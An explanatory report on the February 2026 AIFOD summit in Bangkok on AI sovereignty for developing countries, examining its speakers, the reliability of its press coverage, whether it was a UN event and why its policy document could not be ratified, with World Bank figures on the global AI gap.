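# The February 2026 AI summit in Bangkok and its debate on inclusion and sovereignty

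## What happened at the Bangkok summit?

The AIFOD Bangkok Summit 2026 was a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in developing countries, held from 4 to 6 February 2026 at the United Nations Conference Centre in Bangkok, Thailand. Its theme was "AI for Economic Sovereignty". The organiser, the AI for Developing Countries Forum (AIFOD), is a private body that wants developing countries to build and control their own AI. Over 600 delegates from more than 150 countries attended, according to *Manipur Voice highlights AI sovereignty and inclusion at UN AI Summit*, published on 7 February by India Today NE, a news site covering India's north-east. *AI for All held* (2026), from The Sangai Express, a newspaper in the Indian city of Imphal, gave the same figures and called the event a United Nations summit, which could mislead readers because AIFOD organised it.

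Some participants also knew the Bangkok meeting as AIFOD's "Winter Summit". AIFOD scheduled its next summit for Geneva on 12–14 August 2026, with the theme "Small Takes the Lead" and people from more than 50 countries expected, according to Time Machine's events notice *Geneva Summit 2026*. The Bangkok meeting was separate from the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN Secretary-General was due to co-host on 23 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

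### The ideas behind the theme

Speakers in Bangkok alternated between two similar-sounding terms, the digital divide and the AI divide. The digital divide is the gap between people or countries that have internet access, devices and digital skills and those that do not. The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to make, run and use AI, which takes computing power, data, skilled people and money. A country can close much of the digital divide and still be far behind on AI. Most of its citizens may have a chatbot on their phones while nobody in the country can train such a system, run one on local machines, or check whether its answers make sense locally. According to a United Nations transcript, a UN disaster-risk official made this distinction at another meeting, saying that bridging AI divides means more than widening access because countries also need to be able to develop,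 adapt, evaluate and govern the technology.

The chatbots in question are large language models. Developers train such a model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. With enough training, it can produce fluent language. Because the model learns from this text, a language or region with little digital writing has little influence on it. Training and running models also requires compute, meaning chips and data centres. The largest models need so much that few companies can pay for it, and most of those are American or Chinese. A ministry in a poor country that wants a top model usually rents one from abroad.

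The summit's remedy was AI sovereignty, which is a country's ability to decide how AI is built, run and used on its territory, and to change supplier without serious harm. The word "economic" in the theme also raised the question of who earns the money. Nearly everyone spoke on behalf of the "Global South", a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It includes both India and Antigua and Barbuda, which have very different chances of building anything large.

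### Where the accounts come from

Most public information about the summit comes from people who were involved in it. The organiser, AIFOD, listed the dates, the room (the ESCAP Hall, named after the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific) and a contact person at the forum in the UN's online events calendar. AIFOD's accompanying calendar file gives a start time of 9 am on the Wednesday and an end time of 5 pm on the Friday. These are reliable sources for the time and place, but the entry's "150+ nations" was written before the summit and is not a count of attendance.

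AIFOD also wrote there that the summit would turn developing countries from "AI consumers into AI creators". Nearly every longer account published afterwards contains some version of that phrase, including those in Indian and Bangladeshi newspapers and an American company's press release. The writers may have heard speakers repeat the slogan on stage, but their accounts still follow the organiser's framing closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

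The fullest coverage is in The American Bazaar, a US news site with a mainly Indian-American readership, which ran a long article on each of the first two days. These articles are almost the only source for what people said in the hall, but they are careless. They wrongly put the opening on a Tuesday, wrongly expand the forum's name as "AI for Development" and give Estonia's population as 1.1 million, when it is nearly 1.4 million. They quote only speakers, none of whom disagrees with another. The articles could have come from an organiser's press text or from a sympathetic reporter in a hurry.

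Four Bangladeshi outlets covered the summit, but their reports amount to one source, the press office of the American International University-Bangladesh (AIUB), a private university in Dhaka. All four carry the same story about two AIUB delegates, in the same order and often in the same words. The Financial Express' *AIUB participates in AIFOD summit* (2026) attributes the story to "a statement", and The Daily Star's *AIUB joins global dialogue at AIFOD Winter Summit in Bangkok* appeared among that paper's press releases. Dhaka Tribune's *AIUB participates in Global AIFOD Summit* (2026) is the longest, and TBS Graduates' *AIUB engages in global dialogue on responsible AI at AIFOD Winter Summit* is a shortened version of it. The press office's account is still useful as a second source confirming that one of the panels in The American Bazaar's first article took place and who chaired it.

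India Today NE and The Sangai Express published their reports a day apart, built them around one businessman from the Indian state of Manipur, and used whole phrases in common. They most likely drew on the same press text, so the figure of 600 delegates probably comes from a single source, even though both reports give it.

### Day one: "Truly Ours"

Tshepo Machethe gave the opening keynote on 4 February. According to The American Bazaar, which did not mention his title or employer, he argued that developing nations should stop waiting for someone to include them in decisions about AI. He asked whether his generation would be remembered for having "exported our birthright and imported our poverty", comparing data to the raw materials that countries sell cheaply and buy back as finished goods. The comparison is powerful for an audience full of people from former colonies, but as reported,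 Machethe did not explain how a country would do better with data than it had with raw materials.

E.P. Chet Greene, the foreign minister of Antigua and Barbuda, also spoke at the opening ceremony. He argued for a leading role for small island developing states, a UN category that includes his country, and said the Caribbean and the wider Global South had come to lead and not to observe. Antigua and Barbuda was already an established partner of AIFOD, the summit's organiser. Caymanian Times' *AI and the Future of Work* (2025) reported that the country had co-hosted AIFOD's summit at the UN's Geneva office in January 2025.

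The day's main panel was titled "How Can Developing Countries Build AI That's Truly Ours?" Dip Nandi, an associate dean at AIUB, moderated it and began with statistics, including that high-income countries have 17% of the world's population but control 87% of AI models. (The Daily Star's version of the university's text omits both percentages and has only "most existing AI models".) Nandi divided sovereignty into control over data, the economy and culture, and suggested that local AI might, for example, support climate-resilient farming in South-East Asia or maternal health in sub-Saharan Africa.

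Sebastian Werner, who heads data and AI solutions at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argued on the panel that developing countries don't need to compete with the giant general-purpose models. They can use openly available software to build smaller language models for particular fields, host these themselves and train them further on their own material. He favoured this approach partly because he thought only people who do the work themselves have a chance of catching up. He also warned about poor data, changing the old programmers' saying to "garbage in, very confident garbage out" for language models.

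Sven Soomuste, founder of the Estonian company DigiLa, presented the only national case study. He told the panel that Estonia had moved 99% of its public services online by designing for trust and accountability from the start. A country that runs its public offices on foreign software without owning the underlying procedures, he said, gets "an import bill, not national capability". Estonia is an odd model for this audience because it is a small, rich member of the European Union, and putting public services online is different from building AI. But Soomuste's point about who owns the procedures doesn't depend on the example.

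### Day two: the UN's own software, and other people's data

Vikrant Bhatnagar, who is in charge of human resources technology at the UN's Office of Information and Communications Technology, opened the second day with a keynote titled "Building Digital Sovereignty Together in the AI Age: Lessons from the UN". He drew on the modernisation of Inspira, the UN's personnel system, which serves more than 40,000 staff.

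According to The American Bazaar, Bhatnagar drew two lessons from Inspira. A system on this scale has to balance security against ease of access and users' freedom, and it has to work in offices with vastly different circumstances. He then made the larger claim that global cooperation and digital autonomy can strengthen each other. A personnel system may not be enough to support that claim. Inspira does show that one piece of software can serve people in very unequal places. But a single employer runs it for its own staff and can require them to use it, while the governments in the audience were thinking about buying AI from foreign companies that have no obligations to them. The article has no detail on what went wrong during the modernisation or what it cost, which might have been the most useful information for a visiting official.

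Later that morning, Sönke Lund, a partner at the law firm Écija, moderated a panel called "How Do Developing Nations Keep Data in Our Own Hands?" Mikael Loefstrand, chief executive of AI Data Defense, spoke first. He argued that a government needs to be able to see how others use its data, stop misuse by technical means, and leave a supplier without public services breaking down. He rejected the usual answer of requiring data to stay on servers inside the country. Erin Black, whom the site linked to both the Canterbury Chamber of Commerce and a firm called Connect Consultancy, argued that countries that negotiate one by one do so from weakness. She said they need permanent regional forums and shared research facilities that produce their own data and measurements.

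Ansu Sooful, head of the company Aizatron, spoke about Africa and was the least interested in large-scale infrastructure. He wanted modest systems that work in local languages and use cheap connected sensors, introduced gradually where they prove worthwhile. Sooful called the low-cost AI offered by the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the world's largest data centres, a "poison chalice" because it is convenient at first but later leads to a loss of control over data. He said African business leaders were coming to see this. The panel ended by recommending open-source tools, whose code anyone may inspect and change.

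Another session, on farming and banking, covered computer vision for livestock (software that interprets camera images of animals), models that forecast harvests, and the digital overhaul of the Bank of Punjab, a Pakistani bank. Speakers described long-term planting projections based on past weather records, and the use of data analysis to stabilise volatile farm markets and protect native crops and breeds. This session was the closest to AI already in use in developing countries, but it received the least detailed coverage. The American Bazaar named no speakers and gave no figures, so it is unclear whether farmers' incomes or prices had changed.

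The university's press text includes another example of AI in use, from Carmen Z. Lamagna, a trustee of AIUB and its former vice-chancellor. She described a campus in Bangladesh with around 15,000 students where AI predicts short-term electricity demand and solar output so that managers can match the two. The Bangladeshi papers mention the example next to a meeting that Lamagna and Nandi had with AIFOD's founders about academic collaboration, and it is unclear from their reports whether the summit's audience heard it.

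### Day three and the sessions without a date

The American Bazaar's second article said the third day would focus on "Launch & Commitment". No account of that day, 6 February, has been found, and the reports and participants' statements published since do not show what was launched or who committed to what.

Before the summit, Fintech News Singapore's promotional listing, *AIFOD Bangkok Summit 2026*, invited readers to join over 500 leaders for the launch of "the largest coordinated effort in financial history". None of the newspapers or participants who described the summit afterwards mentions such an effort, which would be a strange omission if it had been launched. A day after the summit closed, India Today NE still described the summit's policy document in the future tense, so delegates probably left without a finished text.

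Two participants' own accounts describe sessions that could have taken place on any of the three days. Pial Khadilla, who directs the South-East Asian work of the Global Institute For Tomorrow, a Hong Kong-based think tank, gave a keynote called "AI: From Adoption to Stewardship". Impact Week's *Pial Khadilla*, her speaker biography, summarizes it as a call for leaders to ask who benefits from AI, who bears the risk and who is accountable when a system fails. Those questions apply to a country's own government as much as to a foreign supplier, and they are largely missing from reports of the panels. According to the biography, AIFOD made Khadilla a Senior Fellow in the ESCAP Hall, and she co-wrote the summit's synthesis report, *2026 and Beyond: Our Collective Path Forward*. It is unclear whether that report is the policy document India Today NE was expecting.

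The other account is a press release of 25 June 2026 from Kavi Global (2026), a data and AI company based in Illinois. Naomi Kaduwela, the head of its innovation arm, led a session on national "AI Centers of Excellence". Under the plan, a government would back a local institute with money and infrastructure, and experts from abroad would mentor its staff. The institute would then train local people and carry out the country's AI projects. Kaduwela presented this as the answer to shortages of capital, compute, context, competency and connectivity. The plan came with a "5:500 Multiplier", the idea that a handful of skilled people can serve hundreds of communities. Kavi Global sells help with setting up such centres. Its release names no country that has one and reports no results, so the multiplier is best read as a sales proposal.

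### The working groups and who took part

Delegates also formed several working groups on particular problems. The coverage names only two, AI for Smaller Communities and AI for Governance, because Haobam Joyremba took part in both. Joyremba, who founded and runs CubeTen Technologies, is the main subject of the two Indian reports. He argued in the groups that AI could improve public services and policy-making in small states, and make government more open, if it fits local conditions. But he said many such places have too little structured digital data to be represented in mainstream language models at all. He also warned against depending on a few multinational companies. The reports do not give the number of groups, their chairs, or anything they agreed on, and Joyremba's views may not reflect the groups' conclusions.

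Both Indian papers describe Joyremba as representing India. Neither mentions a mandate from the Indian government, and "delegate" in these reports seems to mean anyone who attended.

The accounts name fourteen participants. Greene is the only government minister among them and Bhatnagar the only UN official. Nandi and Lamagna came from a university. Six hold senior posts in technology companies (Werner, Soomuste, Loefstrand, Sooful, Joyremba and Kaduwela), and the others are a lawyer, a chamber-of-commerce officer, a think-tank director and Machethe, whose position the coverage does not give. Several of the company representatives recommended public policies that roughly matched their own firms' business. The fourteen are a small and skewed sample of the reported 600 participants, because people with a press office are the most likely to appear in news coverage. Many ministers and civil servants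 may have attended without being mentioned.

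## Was it a United Nations summit, and does its outcome bind anyone?

"UN summit" can mean a meeting that a UN body convened or co-sponsored, one where UN staff spoke, or one held in a UN building. A meeting that the UN convenes can end in commitments by governments, whereas renting a UN hall gives a group only the use of the space. India Today NE wrote that the Bangkok meeting took place "under the aegis of the United Nations", which most readers would take to mean that the UN convened or at least sponsored it.

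### Convener, sponsor, speaker or landlord

Nothing suggests that the UN convened the Bangkok summit. When the UN convenes a summit, the Secretary-General or a UN agency invites the participants and is responsible for the agenda. For example, the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) reported that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, organised the July 2026 AI for Good summit in Geneva with over 50 other UN bodies, and that Switzerland co-convened it. India Today NE used the phrase about the UN's aegis, but one paragraph later it named AIFOD as the organiser of the Bangkok summit. AIFOD's entry in the UN calendar lists Velynne Ji as the contact, and she was already handling the forum's logistics in 2024. The entry is weak evidence either way, because ESCAP, the UN's regional commission, also lists its own intergovernmental meetings in the calendar.

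AIFOD named no UN co-sponsor in the calendar, and neither did the newspapers. It had claimed UN backing for an earlier meeting in Vienna, however. *AI for Developing Countries Forum Concludes with Landmark Declaration* (2024), AIFOD's press release about that meeting, mentions an "endorsement" from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) without explaining who gave it or what it covered. UNODC did take part in the Vienna meeting, where two of its officers gave talks and a third moderated a panel. But even a formal endorsement in 2024 would not cover the Bangkok meeting a year and a half later.

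At least one UN official, Vikrant Bhatnagar, spoke in Bangkok. He talked about the UN's own personnel software, and nobody reported that he committed the organisation to anything. Earlier AIFOD meetings had more UN speakers. In Vienna in 2024, Ana Paula Nishio de Sousa, who led work on digital transformation and AI at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), gave a keynote. Wendy O'Brien of UNODC spoke there about human rights and returned in 2025. Such talks suggest that individual officials, and perhaps their departments, are interested, but they don't make a conference a UN event. UN staff also speak at universities and trade fairs.

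ESCAP lets outsiders as well as UN bodies use its Bangkok centre, so meeting there did not by itself make this a UN summit. A catering tender, copied by BidsFactory as *Provision of Banqueting, Cafeteria and Trolley Services at ESCAP Premises*, says the centre hosts more than 3,000 meetings a year and serves "external clients". ESCAP's *Service Level Agreement* gives a provisional 2026 price of $4,180 a day for the ESCAP Hall, where AIFOD met and which holds up to 1,200 people. Clients from outside the UN pay an additional administrative fee of 13%, compared with 7% for UN bodies. Three days at the outside rate come to about $14,200, or some $24 for each of the 600 reported participants, excluding technicians, room attendants and coffee.

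The rent includes microphones, a sound system and equipment for simultaneous interpretation, so a private conference in the hall can look much like an official one. AIFOD may have paid a different sum, or a UN body or a government may have arranged the booking. The price list does not cover who may hire the rooms or on what conditions, so the hire alone is not evidence that the UN vetted the event's content.

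The UN setting impresses people. In World Pulse's *Empowering the South 2030* (2025), a participant in AIFOD's January 2025 Geneva summit wrote of being honoured to "have been chosen" for a prestigious event at the UN, and praised the UN's involvement in governing AI. AIFOD's publicity makes it easy to mistake its summits for UN events. Journal of Cyber Policy ran its press release for the July 2025 summit under the headline *United Nations Vienna Opens AIFOD 2025 Summer Summit* (2025), although the text names no UN host and describes no opening by the UN. A reporter in Imphal working from similar material could have written "UN summit" in good faith.

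### A forum that lawyers started

AIFOD's *The Inspiring Journey of the AI for Developing Countries Forum* dates the forum's founding to 2023 and credits the idea to a group of technology enthusiasts, lawyers, humanitarian workers and academics. At least four of the seven volunteers on the 2024 organising committee were lawyers or arbitrators, including the co-chair Philip Hackett, a British barrister, and Peter Ruggle, a Swiss lawyer who advised the forum on legal matters.

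Their first concern was also law. AIFOD's *Fair AI for a Fair World*, an early web page, describes the mission as using AI to give people in developing countries equal access to legal services. It also quotes Bernardo Cartoni, an Italian arbitrator, on a 2023 meeting at the UN's Geneva office, where lawyers from 26 countries drew up a declaration on the responsible use of AI in their profession. AIFOD calls its January 2025 summit its third forum, so it apparently counts the 2023 meeting as the first. Within three years of that meeting, the focus had widened from legal services to the economic sovereignty of most of the world's countries.

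Tianze Zhang is the person most closely tied to AIFOD. In 2024 he was on the committee as "Chief Communicator", and later accounts call him AIFOD's founder or co-founder. He has a background in international law and also runs ZAAN.com, a legal services platform, according to *Tianze Zhang*, a speaker biography from the Five Islands AI Conference.

Zhang's different title in 2024 helps to explain where AIFOD came from. He opened and closed that year's Vienna forum as the local chief representative of CIRID, the Independent Center for Research and Dialogue Initiatives, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) established in 1996. CIRID announced the event "in collaboration with" the Swiss Chinese Law Association, according to *AI for Developing Countries Forum 2024 at the UN*, a press release on crypto.news. The association, now called SCLA, describes itself as a community of over 500 chief executives,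 lawyers and others. In *Closing Remarks of AI for Developing Countries Forum 2024 by Tianze Zhang*, Zhang (2024) thanked it as the forum's "executive partner". Hackett was both an adviser to CIRID and a member of SCLA. The 2024 forum therefore looks more like a joint project of two older organisations than the work of a new independent one. By 2025 AIFOD was appearing under its own name.

CIRID may have helped AIFOD get access to UN buildings. Some NGOs have consultative status, an accreditation by the UN's Economic and Social Council that lets them attend and address certain UN meetings. UN offices also deal more readily with accredited NGOs that want to hold an event. CIRID very probably has this status, because the UN's library holds its *Human rights situations that require the Council's attention* (2025), a written statement to the Human Rights Council, which normally takes such statements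 only from NGOs with consultative status. The library's record does not mention CIRID's status. Even if CIRID is accredited, its accreditation would not pass to AIFOD or make either organization part of the UN.

AIFOD met in Vienna in July 2024, Geneva in January 2025, Vienna again in July 2025 and Bangkok in February 2026, and it scheduled another Geneva summit for August 2026. All of these were in UN buildings. The closest it has had to a state sponsor is Antigua and Barbuda, which co-hosted the January 2025 summit. Andrea Jacobs, who worked on AI at that country's Ministry of Legal Affairs, was co-chair of AIFOD, according to SWISDATA, a non-profit organisation whose chief executive, Marian Lux, joined the forum.

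### Legal form, money and membership

AIFOD calls itself a forum, a platform and a movement, none of which is a legal form. Zhang described it in 2024 as "non-commercial" and "non-political". AIFOD gave a Vienna telephone number, but it is unclear whether it is an Austrian association, a company or something else, so it is also unclear who elects its leaders and whether anyone audits its accounts.

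The few available details of AIFOD's funding are typical of a small voluntary body starting out. Entry to the 2024 forum was free, volunteers organised it, and two law firms and two other companies supported it. AIFOD's *Join Our Movement* directs financial sponsors to a separate page from "non-financial" partners, and its *Join as a Volunteer/Consultant* offers consultants "partial remuneration".

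The later membership scheme looks more commercial. SWISDATA described two levels, an entry level called Frontier Explorer and a higher, invitation-only level called Senior Fellow. Candidates need a nomination or invitation, an interview and a committee's approval, although the public can also register for the entry level. On AIFOD's online training site for staff, one course teaches them to explain the benefits of membership by phone, "handle objections professionally" and guide people through registration. Another module uses recordings of real registration calls. The training on objections suggests that membership has a fee, but neither SWISDATA nor the course descriptions mention a price, so it is not certain that members or delegates paid.

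A fee would not be damning. For AI for Good in 2025, the ITU sold a Leaders Pass for 4,900 Swiss francs and a Gold Pass for 890, but gave free general passes to participants from developing countries, students and civil society. AIFOD's purpose is to include such people, so it would be useful to know whether it charges them the same as other participants.

### People from 150 countries, or 150 countries?

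The Bangkok attendance figures look suspicious. AIFOD announced "150+ nations" in advance, The American Bazaar wrote "more than 150 nations" in its report of the opening, and India Today NE repeated the number after the close. Nobody seems to have published a list of participants or countries.

Attendance figures for the other summits also come from AIFOD or from people who took part. For Geneva in January 2025, AIFOD's *Third AI for Developing Countries Forum to Be Held* (2024) predicted 800 attendees, the same as the seating capacity it gave for the room. The figure for Vienna in 2025 comes from Graphic Online's *Reform educational system to incorporate AI*, an interview with Zhang in a Ghanaian newspaper.

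| Summit | Expected beforehand | Reported afterwards | Source of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, July 2024 | – | over 330 people, more than 50 countries | Zhang |
| Geneva, January 2025 | 800 people | over 600 people, more than 100 countries | Five Islands AI Conference |
| Vienna, July 2025 | – | 600 people, over 120 countries | Graphic Online |
| Bangkok, February 2026 | over 500 people in Fintech News Singapore's listing, over 150 countries | over 600 people, more than 150 countries | India Today NE |
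| Geneva, August 2026 | more than 50 countries | – | – |

The headcount of 600 is plausible and would only half fill the ESCAP Hall, but the figure of 150 countries is best treated as the organiser's advance claim, which nobody has confirmed. Attendance stayed at about 600 for three summits running while the reported number of countries rose by half. That is possible, but 150 countries is more than three quarters of the UN's 193 members, and would mean an average of four people per country. The host country, its neighbours and a few rich countries send dozens, which would leave many of the others with a single person. AI for Good had 12,000 participants in 2026 and reached 177 countries, so AIFOD would have come close to that with a twentieth of the people. For its following summit, in Geneva, AIFOD went back to expecting "more than 50 countries", according to Time Machine.

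Even if the count is right, it covers nationalities, or perhaps countries of residence, rather than government delegations, which register differently. Later the same month, in the same building, ESCAP held its annual forum on sustainable development with one registration form for country delegations, by invitation only, and another for NGOs, UN bodies and other observers. For a meeting there in May 2025, the United Nations restricted the country form to "nominated delegates". A government chooses these people and gives the UN their names. They sit behind the country's nameplate, follow instructions from their capital, and can be held to what they agreed. At AIFOD's summits, people apply for themselves and the organiser accepts them, so a Kenyan software developer who attends does not commit Kenya to anything.

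India's case shows how AIFOD's private summits get confused with United Nations events. Haobam Joyremba "represented" the country in Bangkok without any known government mandate. India Today NE described this as his third consecutive appearance at "United Nations platforms", after Geneva and Vienna. AIFOD held its two previous summits in those cities, so the platforms were most likely the same private forum. Joyremba's apparent lack of a mandate means that India had no position in Bangkok, though it doesn't count against him, and he may know far more about Manipur's needs than an official from Delhi.

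Some people at AIFOD's summits represented governments. According to the Caymanian Times, Antigua and Barbuda's team in Geneva in January 2025 consisted of its foreign minister, E.P. Chet Greene, its international trade director, the head of its tourism authority and Jacobs. Sudan's ambassador in Vienna spoke in 2024, and Tajikistan's did in 2025. Nobody has reported how many of the 150 countries at the Bangkok summit, besides Antigua and Barbuda, sent a government representative.

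### Why nobody could ratify the document

India Today NE reported that a main outcome of the summit would be a "consolidated policy document" sent to "member nations for ratification". If that were true, the summit would have been far more important than its coverage suggests.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets rules for how states make treaties, ratification is the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound by a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Usually, negotiators authorised by their governments settle and adopt a text, and representatives then sign it. When a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to carry it out, though the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The government then follows its domestic approval procedure,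 which often includes a vote in parliament. Finally, it delivers a formal document, the instrument of ratification, to the other parties or to whoever keeps the treaty on their behalf. The treaty binds the state once it is in force, which often requires a minimum number of states to ratify it.

Thailand, the summit's host, went through part of this process three months later. In May 2026 the Thai government (2026) announced that its cabinet had approved five draft texts for a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). One was a protocol amending the association's charter to include Timor-Leste as the eleventh member and add an eleventh rice stalk to the emblem. Every member state has to ratify amendments to the charter, so even the change to the emblem needs ratification by all eleven governments.

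The Bangkok document could not begin this process, because no states had negotiated it. Under the convention, a foreign minister can act for his country in making a treaty without producing special written authority, so Greene was probably the only known participant whose office allowed him to commit a state. But a treaty needs more than one state, and nobody reported that he signed anything. It is also unclear who the "member nations" are, because AIFOD's members are individuals, over 5,600 of them according to Graphic Online. If the newspaper meant the UN's member states, a government would first have to bring the text before a UN body, which could then rewrite it.

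AIFOD's Bangkok document was not one of the softer commitments that governments make, either. In April 2026, governments adopted one of these, the Baku-Bangkok Declaration on ageing and social development, at the end of ESCAP's annual session in Bangkok, the Thai newspaper The Nation reported. Thailand's cabinet had approved the draft three days before the date set for its endorsement, according to Thairath Online's *Cabinet Approves Draft Baku Declaration to Advance Lifespan Societies in Asia-Pacific* (2026). A declaration of this sort is a political promise that states do not ratify. Two weeks after AIFOD's summit, more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on AI in New Delhi, whose principles are also voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Even if real delegations from 150 countries had approved AIFOD's text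 by acclamation, that would not have been ratification.

A private text can still have influence if a government takes it up. A friendly government could ask the UN to circulate it as an official document, which would give it a reference number but no legal force. The government could also propose parts of the text in a resolution or copy them into its own laws, but any force would then come from the vote of the General Assembly or the national parliament. Campaigners drafted texts that later fed into treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons, but only after years of persuading governments to take over the negotiations. Antigua and Barbuda would be the obvious country to try this for AIFOD, but there is no public sign that it has.

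There also seems to be no public text of the outcome. In its notice for AIFOD's August summit, Time Machine invited participants to discuss a proposed "Geneva Compact on AI Sovereignty" and did not mention anything from Bangkok that governments were considering.

### The earlier declarations

AIFOD's summits regularly end with a text of this kind. The fullest one available is AIFOD's *AI For Developing Countries Vienna Forum Outcome Declaration* (2024), which Zhang also called the "Vienna Consensus". It has eleven points. Participants called for a greater voice for developing countries in governing AI, agreed that data sovereignty was crucial, and supported education and local innovation. They mostly "recognize", "emphasize" or "identify the importance of" things rather than commit to them. It would be hard to hold anyone to the commitments the declaration does contain. For example, "tech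 companies commit" to providing tools for peacebuilding, but the declaration does not name the companies or the tools.

Two passages could, however, have practical consequences. One is the statement that there can be no fair access to AI without fair and affordable prices, which would be awkward for a company that sells AI to sign. The other, under the tenth point, is that "AI should not be used for making decisions". Read literally, this would rule out software that approves small loans or switches a campus between solar and grid power, which are the kinds of use that AIFOD's speakers like to recommend. Perhaps the drafters meant only grave decisions about people, but governments negotiating a text they had to follow would have spent several days on that sentence.

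The declaration's drafting is loose in other ways. The participants reaffirmed their commitment to the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital cooperation, in July 2024, before governments adopted it that September. The declaration also cites a UN resolution as "GA/12588", the format the UN uses for press releases. General Assembly resolutions have numbers beginning "A/RES".

In its eleventh and most practical point, participants agreed to set up an Implementation Committee to draw up action plans, monitor progress and report regularly. AIFOD presented the committee in its press release as the step that would turn words into "concrete actions". A year later, the press release for the second Vienna summit listed new frameworks and coalitions but did not mention the committee or any report from it. The committee may still have done work that the release left out.

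The Geneva declaration of January 2025 called for fair access to AI, a balance between regulation and innovation, and stronger international cooperation, according to the Human Colossus Foundation, which took part and promotes its own approach to data governance. The Vienna text of six months earlier already contained similar points.

By July 2025 the language had become grander. MENews247's *Global South AI pact agreed at Vienna summit* reported the signing of a "Vienna Conference Consensus", called it "a new international agreement" and counted endorsements by representatives from over 80 countries. The consensus gave guidance on structuring investment partnerships, judging AI by more than short-term profit and pooling resources in regional coalitions. The summit also produced "FAIR Standards", which Zhang told Graphic Online assess AI investments on data sovereignty, ethical investment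 and sustainable impact. SWISDATA's *AIFOD Vienna Summit 2025* describes what are probably the same standards as the "FAIR Framework" and calls them a "new global compact". It says nations worldwide were already applying the framework's principles, but names none.

Graphic Online reported that the 600 delegates at that summit had established frameworks to "redirect $1.2 trillion in AI investments" to emerging markets. In AIFOD's press release, $1.2 trillion is the extra economic output that developing countries might gain by 2035 in a favourable scenario, which Lorenzo Larini, the head of a company called MINT, presented on a panel. This projection was apparently misreported as investment that delegates were already redirecting. The claim that the Bangkok document was "ratified" may likewise have begun as someone's stated hope that governments would take it up.

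### What such a forum is good for

The summit could still have been useful to the people who went. Few people can take part in official meetings. A government with little money sends two or three diplomats, who speak for the ministry and are unlikely to speak for a language community it neglects or a start-up that wants its contracts. In Bangkok, Joyremba could raise the problems of small Indian states without asking anyone in Delhi for permission. In Vienna in 2025, Richard Malcolm Simbil raised a better question than most declarations contain, and one whose answer he has to deal with. Simbil, who works for Papua New Guinea's Ombudsman Commission, which handles complaints about public bodies, asked how to use AI responsibly in a country of 800 languages where most people live in rural areas with few services.

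Small states can also gain standing. Antigua and Barbuda co-hosted the Geneva summit, and its foreign minister gave a keynote to about 600 people, an opportunity that a country of roughly 100,000 seldom gets on its own at a UN conference. But such governments can now raise AI at the UN as well as at private events. According to Global Issues, 135 leaders brought up concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. AIFOD now offers a greater advantage to people who have no seat in the General Assembly than to these governments.

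For them, the contacts may be more useful than any text. Dhaka Tribune reported talks between the Bangladeshi university and AIFOD's founders. If those talks led to a joint project or a student exchange, that would be a modest, checkable result that needed no ratification. No agreement from them has come to light. The ITU's free passes offer people from developing countries a similar chance to make contacts, at an actual UN summit twenty times the size. A smaller forum may still suit newcomers better, because they can more easily get onto a panel and meet the same people again at the next event.

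## How large is the AI gap between rich and poor countries?

The American Bazaar reported that Dip Nandi, the Bangladeshi dean who moderated the summit's main panel, cited figures from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). According to the news site, high-income countries have 17% of the world's people but 87% of its AI models, 91% of its venture capital (money that investors put into young companies in exchange for a share) and 77% of its data centres, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the data centres. All the numbers are in the World Bank report, but the site's descriptions of what they measure are mostly wrong.

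The World Bank sorts countries into four groups by average income, and these don't match the "Global South" of the speeches. Antigua and Barbuda, whose government is the closest to AIFOD, is in the high-income group. China, Brazil and Thailand are upper-middle-income countries, and India and Bangladesh are lower-middle-income. The low-income group has only about 25 countries, mostly African, with 9% of the world's people. Developing countries as a whole have 23% of the capacity, nearly all of it in the two middle groups, but a listener in Bangkok could easily have taken "less than 0.1%" to describe all of them.

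### What the World Bank counted

The 87% refers to "notable" models, which are those that Epoch AI, a research group, considers important. The World Bank used more than 900 models from Epoch AI's list, going back to the 1950s, and assigned each to the country of its first or leading contributor. An American program from 1960 therefore counts as much as a recent version of ChatGPT, and a model by an American and an Indian team counts as American if the American team comes first. The American Bazaar wrote that rich countries "control" these models, which is misleading because some developers let anyone download and modify their models, so a country that has never made a notable model can still run one.

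The 91% covers venture capital for AI start-ups, whereas The American Bazaar wrote about venture capital in general. It is also a running total up to July 2025, so even a large rise in investment in Africa that year would barely change it. American start-ups received more than $500 billion of that total, or 73%. The World Bank warns that data on start-ups in poorer countries is limited, and it seems to have made an error itself. It gives India 27 AI start-ups but also 4% of a worldwide list of about 21,000, which would be around 840.

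The 77% is a share of the electrical capacity, in megawatts, of co-location data centres as of June 2025. Owners of these centres rent space to other organisations. The figure excludes centres that companies such as Google and Amazon build for themselves, so the actual gap in computing power for AI is probably wider. High-income countries have about 72% of co-location centres. The United States has 26% of the centres but nearly 40% of the capacity, because its centres are larger than average. Neither measure shows whether a centre contains the latest AI chips or old machines storing bank records.

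### The gap per person

High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but 87% of notable AI models. Per person, that is about 33 times as many models as the rest of the world has. The same calculation gives a gap of about 16 to 1 for data-centre capacity and 49 to 1 for AI venture capital.

Part of the AI gap reflects the ordinary gap in wealth. High-income countries produce 64% of the world's output, and their output per person is about nine times that of other countries. Wealth doesn't explain the whole gap, especially in models. For each dollar of output, high-income countries have nearly four times as many notable models as other countries, but less than twice as much data-centre capacity.

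The group of "everyone else" also includes China, which changes some of the results enormously. The World Bank's figures, with the missing shares worked out by subtraction, come to:

| Share of world total | High-income countries | China | Other low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% | 17% | 65% |
| Economic output | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| Notable AI models, 1950s to June 2025 | 87% | 13% | 0.3% |
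| Venture capital in AI start-ups, to July 2025 | 91% | 8% | under 2% |
| Co-location data-centre capacity, June 2025 | 77% | 7% | 16% |
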